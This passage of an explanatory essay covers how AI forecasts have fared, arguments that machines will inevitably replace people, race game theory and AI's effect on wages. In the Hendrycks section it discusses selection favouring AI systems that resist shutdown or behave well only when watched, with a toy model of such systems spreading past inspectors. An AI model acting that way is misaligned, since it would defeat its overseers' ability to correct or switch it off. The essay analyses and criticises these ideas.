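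Kevin Kelly had proposed another pattern, in which people predict that AI will arrive around the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of it, so they rejected the idea. Their test didn't measure how many people expected AI to arrive while they were still in good health.

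Even if people habitually say "twenty years", some of those forecasts could still be right. A 2012 forecast that AI was 16 to 25 years away meant 2028 to 2037, a range that includes many of today's forecasts. There is more reason for suspicion when the predicted date keeps moving later as time passes. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that, apart from the very oldest predictions, earlier and later ones look a similar range of years ahead. This is weak evidence that decades of new information had made little difference to what people predicted.

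### Recent forecasts that were too slow

In 1963 Shannon wrote that people's prophecies about technology are usually "far too conservative" because they extrapolate in a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially.

In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed researchers about when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall in 2023. Researchers surveyed in mid-2022 were less accurate. They expected it to take years for a machine to write a good school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months.

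Their largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems. Less than two years later, AI helped to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. Armstrong and Sotala had picked it in 2012 as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date.

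Todd, who reports the 2054 figure, had given a Millennium-standard result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who took a leader's "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

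His forecasts for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, seemed bold but soon proved too low. In August 2025 he predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for such errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether that would last, he often forecast a pace about halfway between the old and the new. He also underrated small gains in low scores, though going from 2% to 4% can be as big an advance as going from 10% to 20%.

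The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast a time horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. A model reached that range before the survey closed. Todd had predicted 6 hours and in October thought he was on track. If the indirect estimate of 26.7 hours that Naam reported for September is right, Todd's forecast was also far too low.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades company leaders more harshly than Todd does. By August it had judged five prominent predictions and found one correct, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Three of the four failures were predictions for 2025 by heads of AI companies: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human. The ledger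 collects the most prominent predictions and counts any that miss their deadline as failures, whereas Todd allows up to a year's grace. A year's delay matters a great deal to an employer planning for 2025, but very little when the dispute is over whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2060.

### The AI Digest survey

Some forecasters did not underestimate progress on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and social media. The group was unusual in that half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Most of those who had worked on AI had done so for five years or less. Epoch AI compared the group's median answers with the results.

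| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
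| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These enthusiasts were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Todd's forecast, made months later and for a date a year further ahead, was lower. They did worse outside the laboratory, expecting about half as much revenue as the companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. Part of the revenue error came from starting with an out-of-date figure, but many also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew 4.8-fold. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to "high", which it did.

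### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors filled *AI 2027* with dated figures, so it offers more to check than most scenarios. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the pace of events with the pace in the scenario. For example, the scenario had valuations of AI companies reaching $500 billion in June 2025, two months after it came out. OpenAI, worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, reached that valuation by October. This took six months instead of two, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

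The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that progress across all its quantitative predictions for 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind, with the best reaching 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion a year against $18 billion. METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, kept up with a typical run of the project's 2025 model, but advanced at only two-thirds the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error.

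By July 2026 further data had raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in October Todd put it at 70–90%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. If the time since April 2025 is stretched to fit a 65% pace, that period moves to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At a 75% pace, it moves to between August 2027 and December 2028. Both calculations assume that every stage of the scenario slows by the same proportion. The predictions graded so far cover its early part, before AI does much of the research, so they hardly test its claim about how fast AI progresses afterwards.

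AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its authors' median dates for AGI, which moved a good deal over that period. Some of the medians are reconstructed from old remarks.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
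| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers exaggerated the shift by comparing the year the authors had once thought most likely with their new median. Still, Kokotajlo's median slipped by about three and a half years between January 2025, when it was 2027, and January 2026. This fits the sceptics' complaint that the date keeps receding. But over the longer run both men's dates moved much earlier, which does not fit it, and in November 2026 the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier again. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but dates that shift by years in both directions within two years are too imprecise for the difference between 2028 and 2031 to mean much.

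### From one-year questions to human-level AI

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests that this is because forecasters such as Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what high scores mean. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. He and Lifland could both forecast next year's scores perfectly and still have timelines that differ by decades.

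Predicting a benchmark score is a different skill from predicting how much work AI will still be unable to do. RE-Bench is a good example. Its seven machine-learning problems are well defined and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. The best model passed the human experts' baseline in 2025, as the forecasters expected, but a year later AI still could not do the most important parts of the research alone.

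The recent misses are also fewer independent tests than they seem. When AI improves faster than expected, its scores in mathematics, coding and security all beat their forecasts together, and revenue probably does too. A forecaster who guessed right about that one acceleration will look skilled on a dozen questions. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge best when they repeat the same task and soon learn whether they were right. Forecasters can practise this way on one-year questions, but not on human-level AI, because it can arrive only once.

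A fairer test would use questions that people with early and late dates answer differently. The questions should be about work rather than benchmarks, and be settled in two to five years. Forecasters might estimate the probability that a large software company will have replaced most of its programmers by 2029, or that an AI system will improve over six months in a job as much as a new employee does. Their forecasts should also have to be more accurate than a simple extension of the current trend, since making one takes no special skill.

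Forecasts can be scored if they state probabilities. The score is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 question about the Millennium Prize Problems, a panellist who said 81% now scores 0.04, while one who said 30% scores 0.49.

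No single question, not even whether AGI arrives, can tell us much about which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 10%. If it arrives, a reader who trusted them equally should favour the first by 5 to 1. If it doesn't, the reader should favour the second by only 9 to 5, because the first also gave that outcome a 50% chance. If they gave the same pair of probabilities on ten unrelated questions and none of the events happened, the odds in favour of the second would be more than 350 to 1.

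## Arguments that replacement by machines is inevitable

Even if human-level AI arrives by 2030, machines might never replace people. Many people still think that replacement must follow, and the idea is much older than computers. As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich recall in *The Selfish Machine?*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world, and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us.

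Machines could take over people's work, take control of society, or exist in place of humans, and none of these has to lead to the next. Replacement is conditionally inevitable if it is certain to happen as long as AI development continues, and unconditionally inevitable if it is certain to happen whatever people decide. Trying to prevent replacement would be pointless only if it were unconditionally inevitable.

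### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, the reinforcement-learning pioneer, gave a compact version of the argument in the 2025 interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. It has four premises:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
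4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Because he includes augmented humans, his prediction would come true even if people used AI to enhance themselves and stayed in charge, without machines replacing anyone.

Recent progress makes it plausible that AI will pass human level. Developers have got this far without understanding intelligence, because training produces designs that nobody could have written. The premises about control and power are more doubtful.

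Nobody runs the world today, but the argument holds only if nobody ever will. Restraint would also take less agreement than the argument implies, because the few governments and companies able to build superintelligence could agree not to build it while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Sutton himself argues against such agreements. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a 2025 speech in which he criticised calls to pause AI or limit its computing power.

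The weakest premise is that the most intelligent things gain power. It is a poor rule for people. Physicists built the atomic bomb, for example, but politicians decided what to do with it. The rule works better for species. According to Boudry and Friederich, people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals, and the fate of many wild species depends on human decisions. But no other species designed us, chose what we would want, or kept the ability to switch us off. Whether superintelligent machines gain power depends on whether their designers can do those things reliably. Current methods are imperfect, which is a good reason to worry that Sutton may be right, but this does not show that replacement is inevitable.

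Sutton is also much surer of the outcome than of the date. BetaKit reports that he had earlier estimated a 25% chance that something resembling artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2040.

### Machines as heirs

Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, expected machines to surpass people in mind and body in about fifty years, and wrote that humanity might regard them as a "worthy successor". In his account, though, people on Earth lose their work but keep control. Robots run the industries, and voters tax robot companies to pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. The robots can't vote, and people design them to enjoy serving. Voters also have laws written into the companies' software, and law-abiding companies suppress any company that goes wrong.

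The most intelligent beings on Earth would then be working to support pensioners, the opposite of what Sutton's rule predicts. Moravec expects machines to outgrow people in space instead. In his scenario, anyone who wants to become a superintelligent machine must give up their legal status as a human and leave the planet. Human law does not apply in space, so machines redesign themselves as they like, and those that fall behind risk being eaten by their neighbours.

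This replacement happens only if voters let people and companies leave Earth. The argument is weakest in assuming that the arrangement on Earth would last. Moravec saw that activity in space might threaten Earth and suggested that robot companies could defend the planet, but they would be defending it against minds that had grown without restriction. His account shows how people could keep control for a time after losing their jobs, but it gives little reason to expect them to keep it forever.

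Hanson treats the machines as family. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues as follows:

1. A person's "genes", in a broad sense, are whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants. For at least ten thousand years, most of them have been in culture rather than DNA.
2. People are giving AIs their culture, including laughter, friendship, art and law, and AIs will pass much of it on to the AIs they build.
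3. AIs are therefore our descendants, and natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, however strange those descendants are.

Hanson concludes that treating AIs as rivals is an evolutionary mistake. He compares it to banning people from leaving Earth because their descendants in space might one day outnumber ours. In his view, human values would keep changing even without AI, so our distant descendants would displace us and our way of life anyway.

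The argument fails when Hanson moves from what natural selection favours to what people should want. Natural selection also favours having as many surviving children as possible, but few people feel obliged to do so. Children usually take over without force as their parents age and die, whereas AI could displace people who are alive now, along with their children. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* adds that values do change from one generation to the next, but the earlier generations don't endorse the change.

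Hanson argues about how people should regard AI, and does not claim that it is bound to replace them. He opens his essay by regretting that society has held back nuclear energy and genetic engineering, so he evidently believes that people can restrain a technology. He is urging them not to restrain AI.

### Selection among competing AIs

Neither Moravec nor Hanson explains why machines would turn against the people who made them. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on *A Definition of AGI*, thinks competition could have that effect. Hendrycks (2024), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives two premises and a conclusion:

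1. Evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
3. Future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because they differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers adopt some more widely than others. Selection can favor "selfish" systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, if one system is easy to switch off and another has become too useful or too entangled in a company's operations to remove, more copies of the second will survive.

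The argument's premises are that natural selection "may" dominate, but its conclusion is about what AI agents "will" be like. Boudry and Friederich challenge this weak point. They accept that AI meets the three conditions but consider it a marginal case of natural selection, because people choose which systems to keep and can foresee some of the effects of their changes. They compare it to domestication, in which breeders can select animals for docility. Developers also copy ideas from competitors and make large planned changes, whereas evolution in the wild mostly proceeds by small, unplanned changes. They agree that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

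In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks offered verbal arguments when he should have built a model. Even a simple model helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose that 1% of AI systems resist being switched off, and that these spread 10% faster than the rest in each generation. They outnumber the others after about 49 generations, which could be a short time for software. But if inspectors find and delete more than one in eleven of the resistant systems in every generation, those systems die out.

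The outcome therefore depends on how well people can detect the trait they want to remove. A dog breeder can see which puppies bite, but a company may be unable to tell an obedient system from one that behaves well only when someone is checking, and it would then select for the appearance of obedience. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where the trait is hard to detect, but even there it is conditional, since he proposes safeguards and international cooperation to counteract the selection.

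### Technology that nobody chooses

*The future of AI is already written*, published by the start-up Mechanize, goes further than any of these. Its authors, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), argue that civilisation's course is already fixed "to a first approximation", like that of a stream running down into a valley. Their argument has three main premises:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, and someone soon makes each one once it becomes possible.
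2. Attempts to prevent a technology fail if it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.
3. AI that replaces workers entirely will offer such an advantage over AI that only assists them, because it removes the need for human effort.

They conclude that AI will eventually do virtually all human jobs, and that people can only choose whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it. Ege Erdil, one of the three, has also argued that human-level AI is decades away, so someone can firmly believe replacement is inevitable without expecting it soon.

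The first premise rests on cases in which people independently invented the same thing. Such cases show at most that people will discover how to do something, not that societies will allow it on a large scale. The third premise depends on how employers and customers behave, and on what machines cost.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which its qualifications make hard to test. Barnett and colleagues explain the restraint of nuclear power by the availability of other fuels, and the absence of human cloning by the decades it would take to bring any advantage. Both explanations are reasonable, but if they can exclude every technology that people have held back because it was too replaceable or too slow to bring an advantage, no past success at restraint could count against the premise. They also allow that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology. A delay of fifty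 years would matter a great deal to anyone alive today, even if it didn't change the eventual outcome.

Luke Drago, who runs a start-up that aims for AI to assist people, replied in *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, that the Mechanize view is "more akin to faith than law". He accepts that technological forces are powerful, but thinks that people can steer them by building attractive alternatives, as they did with renewable energy. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that Mechanize expects technology to keep advancing for the foreseeable future but treats political organisation as fixed. Humanity is bad at acting together now, he argues, but its ability to do so can also grow.

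### Whether rivals have to race

All these arguments rely heavily on competition. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He writes that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thinks AI was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor.

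Companies and countries might still be able to stop AI together, even though any one of them may well be unable to stop it alone. An example from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, shows the difference. Two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first, and a higher number is better.

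| What the two countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A races, B holds back | 12, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 12 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 12 instead of 10, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, though each would have got 10 if both had held back.

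The payoffs for the trust dilemma come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). They differ from those of the prisoner's dilemma only in that a country racing alone gets 2 instead of 12. A now does better by holding back if B holds back, but still does better by racing if B races. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects of the other. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) attributes defection to both greed and fear in a prisoner's dilemma, but only to fear in a trust dilemma.

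A doesn't have to trust B completely for holding back to be the better choice. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better when *p* is greater than 1/9. If joint restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be greater than 1/2.

Which game governments are playing depends on how much they would gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman argue that they would gain much less than advocates of racing assume. If superintelligence could defeat any army, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it, rivals would have reason to attack before it was ready, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. But they also give an example in which racing makes sense. In it, a government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance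 of disaster, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that its rival will build it, which the government considers just as bad as the disaster. The government will therefore build it, but would hold back if inspections could cut the 20% to 5%.

Other researchers model the choice differently. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND's Abraham, Kavner and Moon, is more pessimistic, as its title suggests. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and loss of control to the model could make cooperation possible.

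In the game studied in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), restraint is hard because unsafe development earns a player more points in every round, whatever the other player does. Two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, two safe players can expect to earn more over the whole game than two unsafe players, even though either could still earn more in any single round by being unsafe.

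In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a disaster must be for a self-interested country to hold back from racing. They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of disaster but makes a country more likely to win, and they measure the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Their formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable countries.

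| Situation | Holding back is best if the rival does too | Holding back is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Cost above 1.6 | Cost above 8.9 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefit | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, but the outcome is less predictable | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |

Both countries race if the cost is below the lower threshold, face a trust dilemma if it is between the two thresholds, and hold back without needing to trust each other if it is above the higher one. Anyone who believes that uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everybody would presumably put the cost well above 1.6.

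Rivals are harder to restrain when one is ahead. Suppose the winner takes all, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. The leader holds back once the cost exceeds about 1.4, even if its rival races. The country behind keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

Roussel and colleagues use the term "moratorium" for a country's choice to hold back, but in their formulas one country always ends up with superintelligence, even when both hold back. The model therefore shows when countries would choose to build it slowly and safely, not when they would choose never to build it. This counts against the claim that a reckless race is inevitable, but it doesn't bear on whether superintelligence itself is inevitable.

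Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would need the largest data centres, but they admit that better algorithms could change this. Algorithms have been improving quickly, so a project that needs a giant data centre today could eventually run in an ordinary one.

### Sooner or later, someone will build it

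Even a good agreement might fail one day. The economist David Friedman argued in Cato Unbound in 2018 that a useful technology has to be acceptable "only somewhere", and that the world contains many countries with different politics and prejudices. Given enough time, one of them seems bound to go ahead with it.

Whether this is right depends on how the yearly chance changes over time. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody builds superintelligence, the chance that nobody does so for a century is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. The chance that somebody does is therefore about 87%, and it approaches 100% over longer periods.

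Now suppose the yearly chance starts at 2% but halves every 20 years, as countries improve their inspections and get used to the ban. Summed over all future years, these chances come to only about 0.58, so the chance that somebody ever builds it is 1 − *e*^(−0.58), or about 44%.

| Years from now | Constant 2% a year | Starting at 2% and halving every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 25% |
| 50 | 64% | 38% |
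| 100 | 87% | 43% |
| 200 | 98% | 44% |
| Forever | Certain | 44% |

"Sooner or later" therefore means "certainly" only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. They do if the chance never drops below some minimum above zero. With a minimum of 0.1% a year, somebody would eventually build superintelligence, but the overall chance could take about 700 years to reach 50%, and people might regard that long a delay as a success.

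Nobody knows the real figures, and the starting chance matters as much as the rate at which it falls. If several companies are close to superintelligence and the chance that somebody builds it is 50% a year, halving that chance every 20 years makes almost no difference, because somebody will almost certainly build it within the first decade. The chance could also rise as computing gets cheaper. If it started at 2% a year and doubled every 20 years, the cumulative chance would pass 87% after about 43 years instead of 100.

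A longer wait for superintelligence gives more groups a chance to build it, but it also gives governments more time to establish restraint. Suppose the yearly chance of replacement would be 2% if superintelligence could be built today, and restraint halves that chance every 20 years. If nobody can build superintelligence for the first 40 years, the yearly chance will have fallen to 0.5% by then, and the total chance will never exceed about 13%. If governments don't use those 40 years to establish restraint, the delay only postpones replacement.

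The claim that someone will build superhuman AI is therefore most convincing if timelines are short. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, governments have very little time to agree on anything. If superintelligence is a century away, anyone who calls it inevitable is predicting a century of politics as well as technology.

These figures also concern only whether somebody builds superintelligence. People would still have to adopt it, or it would have to overpower them, before it replaced anyone.

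### Whether replacement would be good

Some people who predict replacement also welcome it, and sometimes treat the prediction as a reason to welcome it. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton says that AI can be seen as the universe's "inevitable next big step", and that anyone who sees it that way should welcome it. But being inevitable doesn't make something good. Aging is inevitable, for example, and people still spend a great deal on treating the diseases of old age.

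Mechanize also gives reasons to want full automation. Barnett and colleagues expect it to bring enormous wealth, longer lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a writer who largely shares their view that technology shapes society, objects that they argue at length that full automation will happen but only list attractive possibilities when they discuss whether it would be good. They don't explain why people who are no longer needed for work would receive any of the benefits.

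This approval is called successionism, and in 2026 writers argued over what the word covers. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who defines successionists as people who consider AI humanity's rightful heir and possible moral superior, and want to hand the world over to it even if people go extinct. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, gives the example of the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who describes people as an intermediate step towards AI. Teslo, who had recently moved to San Francisco, adds that successionism doesn't seem to be a common view there.

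Torres, a critic of the whole idea, thinks the term hides a larger group who want to replace the human species with enhanced or digital versions of themselves. Some of them say ordinary people could live alongside these successors. Torres considers this wholly implausible, because ordinary people would be useless to the successors and would use up resources. This is another argument for conditional inevitability. Its weakest premise is that powerful beings get rid of whatever they have no use for. That would depend on what the successors valued, and people already spend money protecting animals they have no use for.

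Teslo is more concerned about what she calls handoverism, the view that humanity should survive but let a benevolent AI direct its future, so that machines replace people in control of society. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned with their values. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and asks what would become of democracy and consent.

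A person can believe that replacement by machines is inevitable without welcoming it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by AI was not the outcome he preferred, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, "which we cannot stop at this point". Someone could also welcome replacement but doubt that it will happen.

Sutton's position is less settled than his talk suggests. He told Patel that people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or as alien and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship is a weak reason to hand over power, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to give power to a generation of them. Sutton also said that any change should be voluntary. But if people can prevent succession by refusing it, it isn't unconditionally inevitable.

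### How the belief can help to bring it about

In a trust dilemma, expecting a race is enough to start one. With the payoffs above, a country should race if it thinks its rival has less than a one-in-nine chance of holding back. The rival should race too if it knows this, even though both would have preferred that neither race. Each will then see the other racing and conclude that it was right. The same applies to a company that builds AI because it is sure that others will if it doesn't.

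People can also profit from the belief. According to *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, venture capitalists like sales pitches that present a technology as bound to succeed, so founders learn to describe it that way. *The inevitability fetish* calls the claim to inevitability the "ideological core" of AI. Mechanize ends its essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". The company gains if readers believe its argument, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

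Nobody has measured how much the belief in inevitability speeds up AI development, and it may matter less than money. Amodei says AI is hard to restrain mainly because companies stand to make trillions of dollars a year from it. They would want that money even if they thought a halt was possible. Public demand is a less likely explanation. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

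Beliefs can also have the opposite effect. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, countries respond to how bad they think a loss of control would be. The team argues that this fear has been growing since 2023, citing public warnings by leading researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. A government that comes to fear superintelligence more than it fears its rival has a reason to hold back, unless it believes that holding back is useless.

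## Whether machines that outperform people must replace them

Even if nobody holds AI back and machines come to do every job better than any person, employers would not necessarily stop hiring people. In the early nineteenth century the economist David Ricardo explained why a country can gain by trading with another that is worse at making everything, and the same reasoning applies to people and machines.

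### Comparative advantage

Ricardo's principle is comparative advantage, which means being better at one thing relative to the other things one could do. The economics blogger Noah Smith applies it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion). In his example, a given amount of computing can do either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200, but anything else she could do in that hour is worth less.

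| Who sees the patient | Value of the AI's work | Value of the doctor's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | $1,000 | Under $200 | Under $1,200 |
| The doctor | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The AI is five times as good at medicine, but using it for the appointment means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the doctor. An investor who types very fast still hires a secretary for the same reason.

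The example works only if there is enough computing for just one of the two jobs. With twice as much, the AI could do both. Smith accepts this and claims only that people might keep plentiful, well-paid jobs if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who does which task but not how much the task pays. Around a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished, even though they have comparative advantages like everyone else.

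### The limit on wages

Pay for a task can't stay above the cost of having a machine do it, because employers would switch to the machine. In Smith's example, an appointment with the AI is worth five with the doctor, so a fifth of the computing for an AI appointment can match one of hers. If that computing costs $2,000 per AI appointment, matching her costs $400, and she can charge her full $200. If the price falls to $500, she can charge at most $100, and if it falls to $50, at most $10.

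Smith thinks comparative advantage would still matter even if computing were abundant. He argues that as AI makes society richer, people will spend more on AI's most valuable uses, so the opportunity cost of diverting it to anything else will rise without limit.

*We Won't be Missed*, by the economist Restrepo (2025), is less comforting. Its model assumes that enough computing can do any kind of work, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. Restrepo calls work, such as producing energy, a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, perhaps including crafts and live performance, is supplementary. If any bottleneck work were left to people alone, their limited number would hold back the whole economy, so in the model machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, alongside people or instead of them. Similarly, when a very large country trades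 two goods with a small one, the large country can end up making both and setting their relative prices.

If all work is bottleneck work, the economy's output ends up as

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the total supply of computing, *H* is the computing it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output that each unit of computing adds. A worker earns *A* times the computing that he or she saves. Because *A* settles at a fixed value, wages don't fall to zero, but they stop rising with the economy. Supplementary work doesn't offer a way out, since machines would take it over if it paid more than they cost.

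More efficient AI doesn't necessarily lower wages in this model. If AI became twice as efficient at everything, *A* would double and each worker would save half as much computing, so wages would stay the same. A worker's wage falls when AI improves faster at that worker's job than at other jobs.

Labour's share of total income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which approaches zero as computing grows, though this could take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's computing, *Q*, at about 10²¹ operations a second. If replacing a person took 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, replacing eight billion people would take about 10²⁵, which is *H*. Labour's share would fall to half when *Q* equalled *H*, so computing would first have to grow roughly ten-thousandfold. Computing has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace this would take roughly another quarter of a century. It would happen sooner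 if machines could do people's jobs with much less computing than a brain uses.

Wages can be a small share of a huge economy and still add up to a lot of money. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before the machines arrived. He argues that a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to. If markets are efficient, workers who stay outside the zone must produce and earn at least that much.

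This applies to workers as a group, but some could still become much poorer. If computing is plentiful and each job is automated once software is good enough, a worker's pay drops suddenly when machines learn the last task that only people with the worker's skills could do. The argument also assumes that the zone can buy enough land and energy in competition with data centres. Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of both. Smith worries that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food, and he favours limits on how much land and energy data centres may take.

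There may also be tasks that machines can never do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing they require. Wages stay high as long as labour is scarce compared with capital, so people could earn high wages for a very long time if there were always harder tasks left for them. But the human brain has finite computing power. This suggests a limit to the difficulty of the tasks people can do, which machines would eventually pass as computing power grows.

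### Horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that workers would lose their importance, as horses had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's 2015 article *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* gives the American figures. Despite railways and the telegraph, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Then cars and tractors replaced them, and by 1960 only three million were left.

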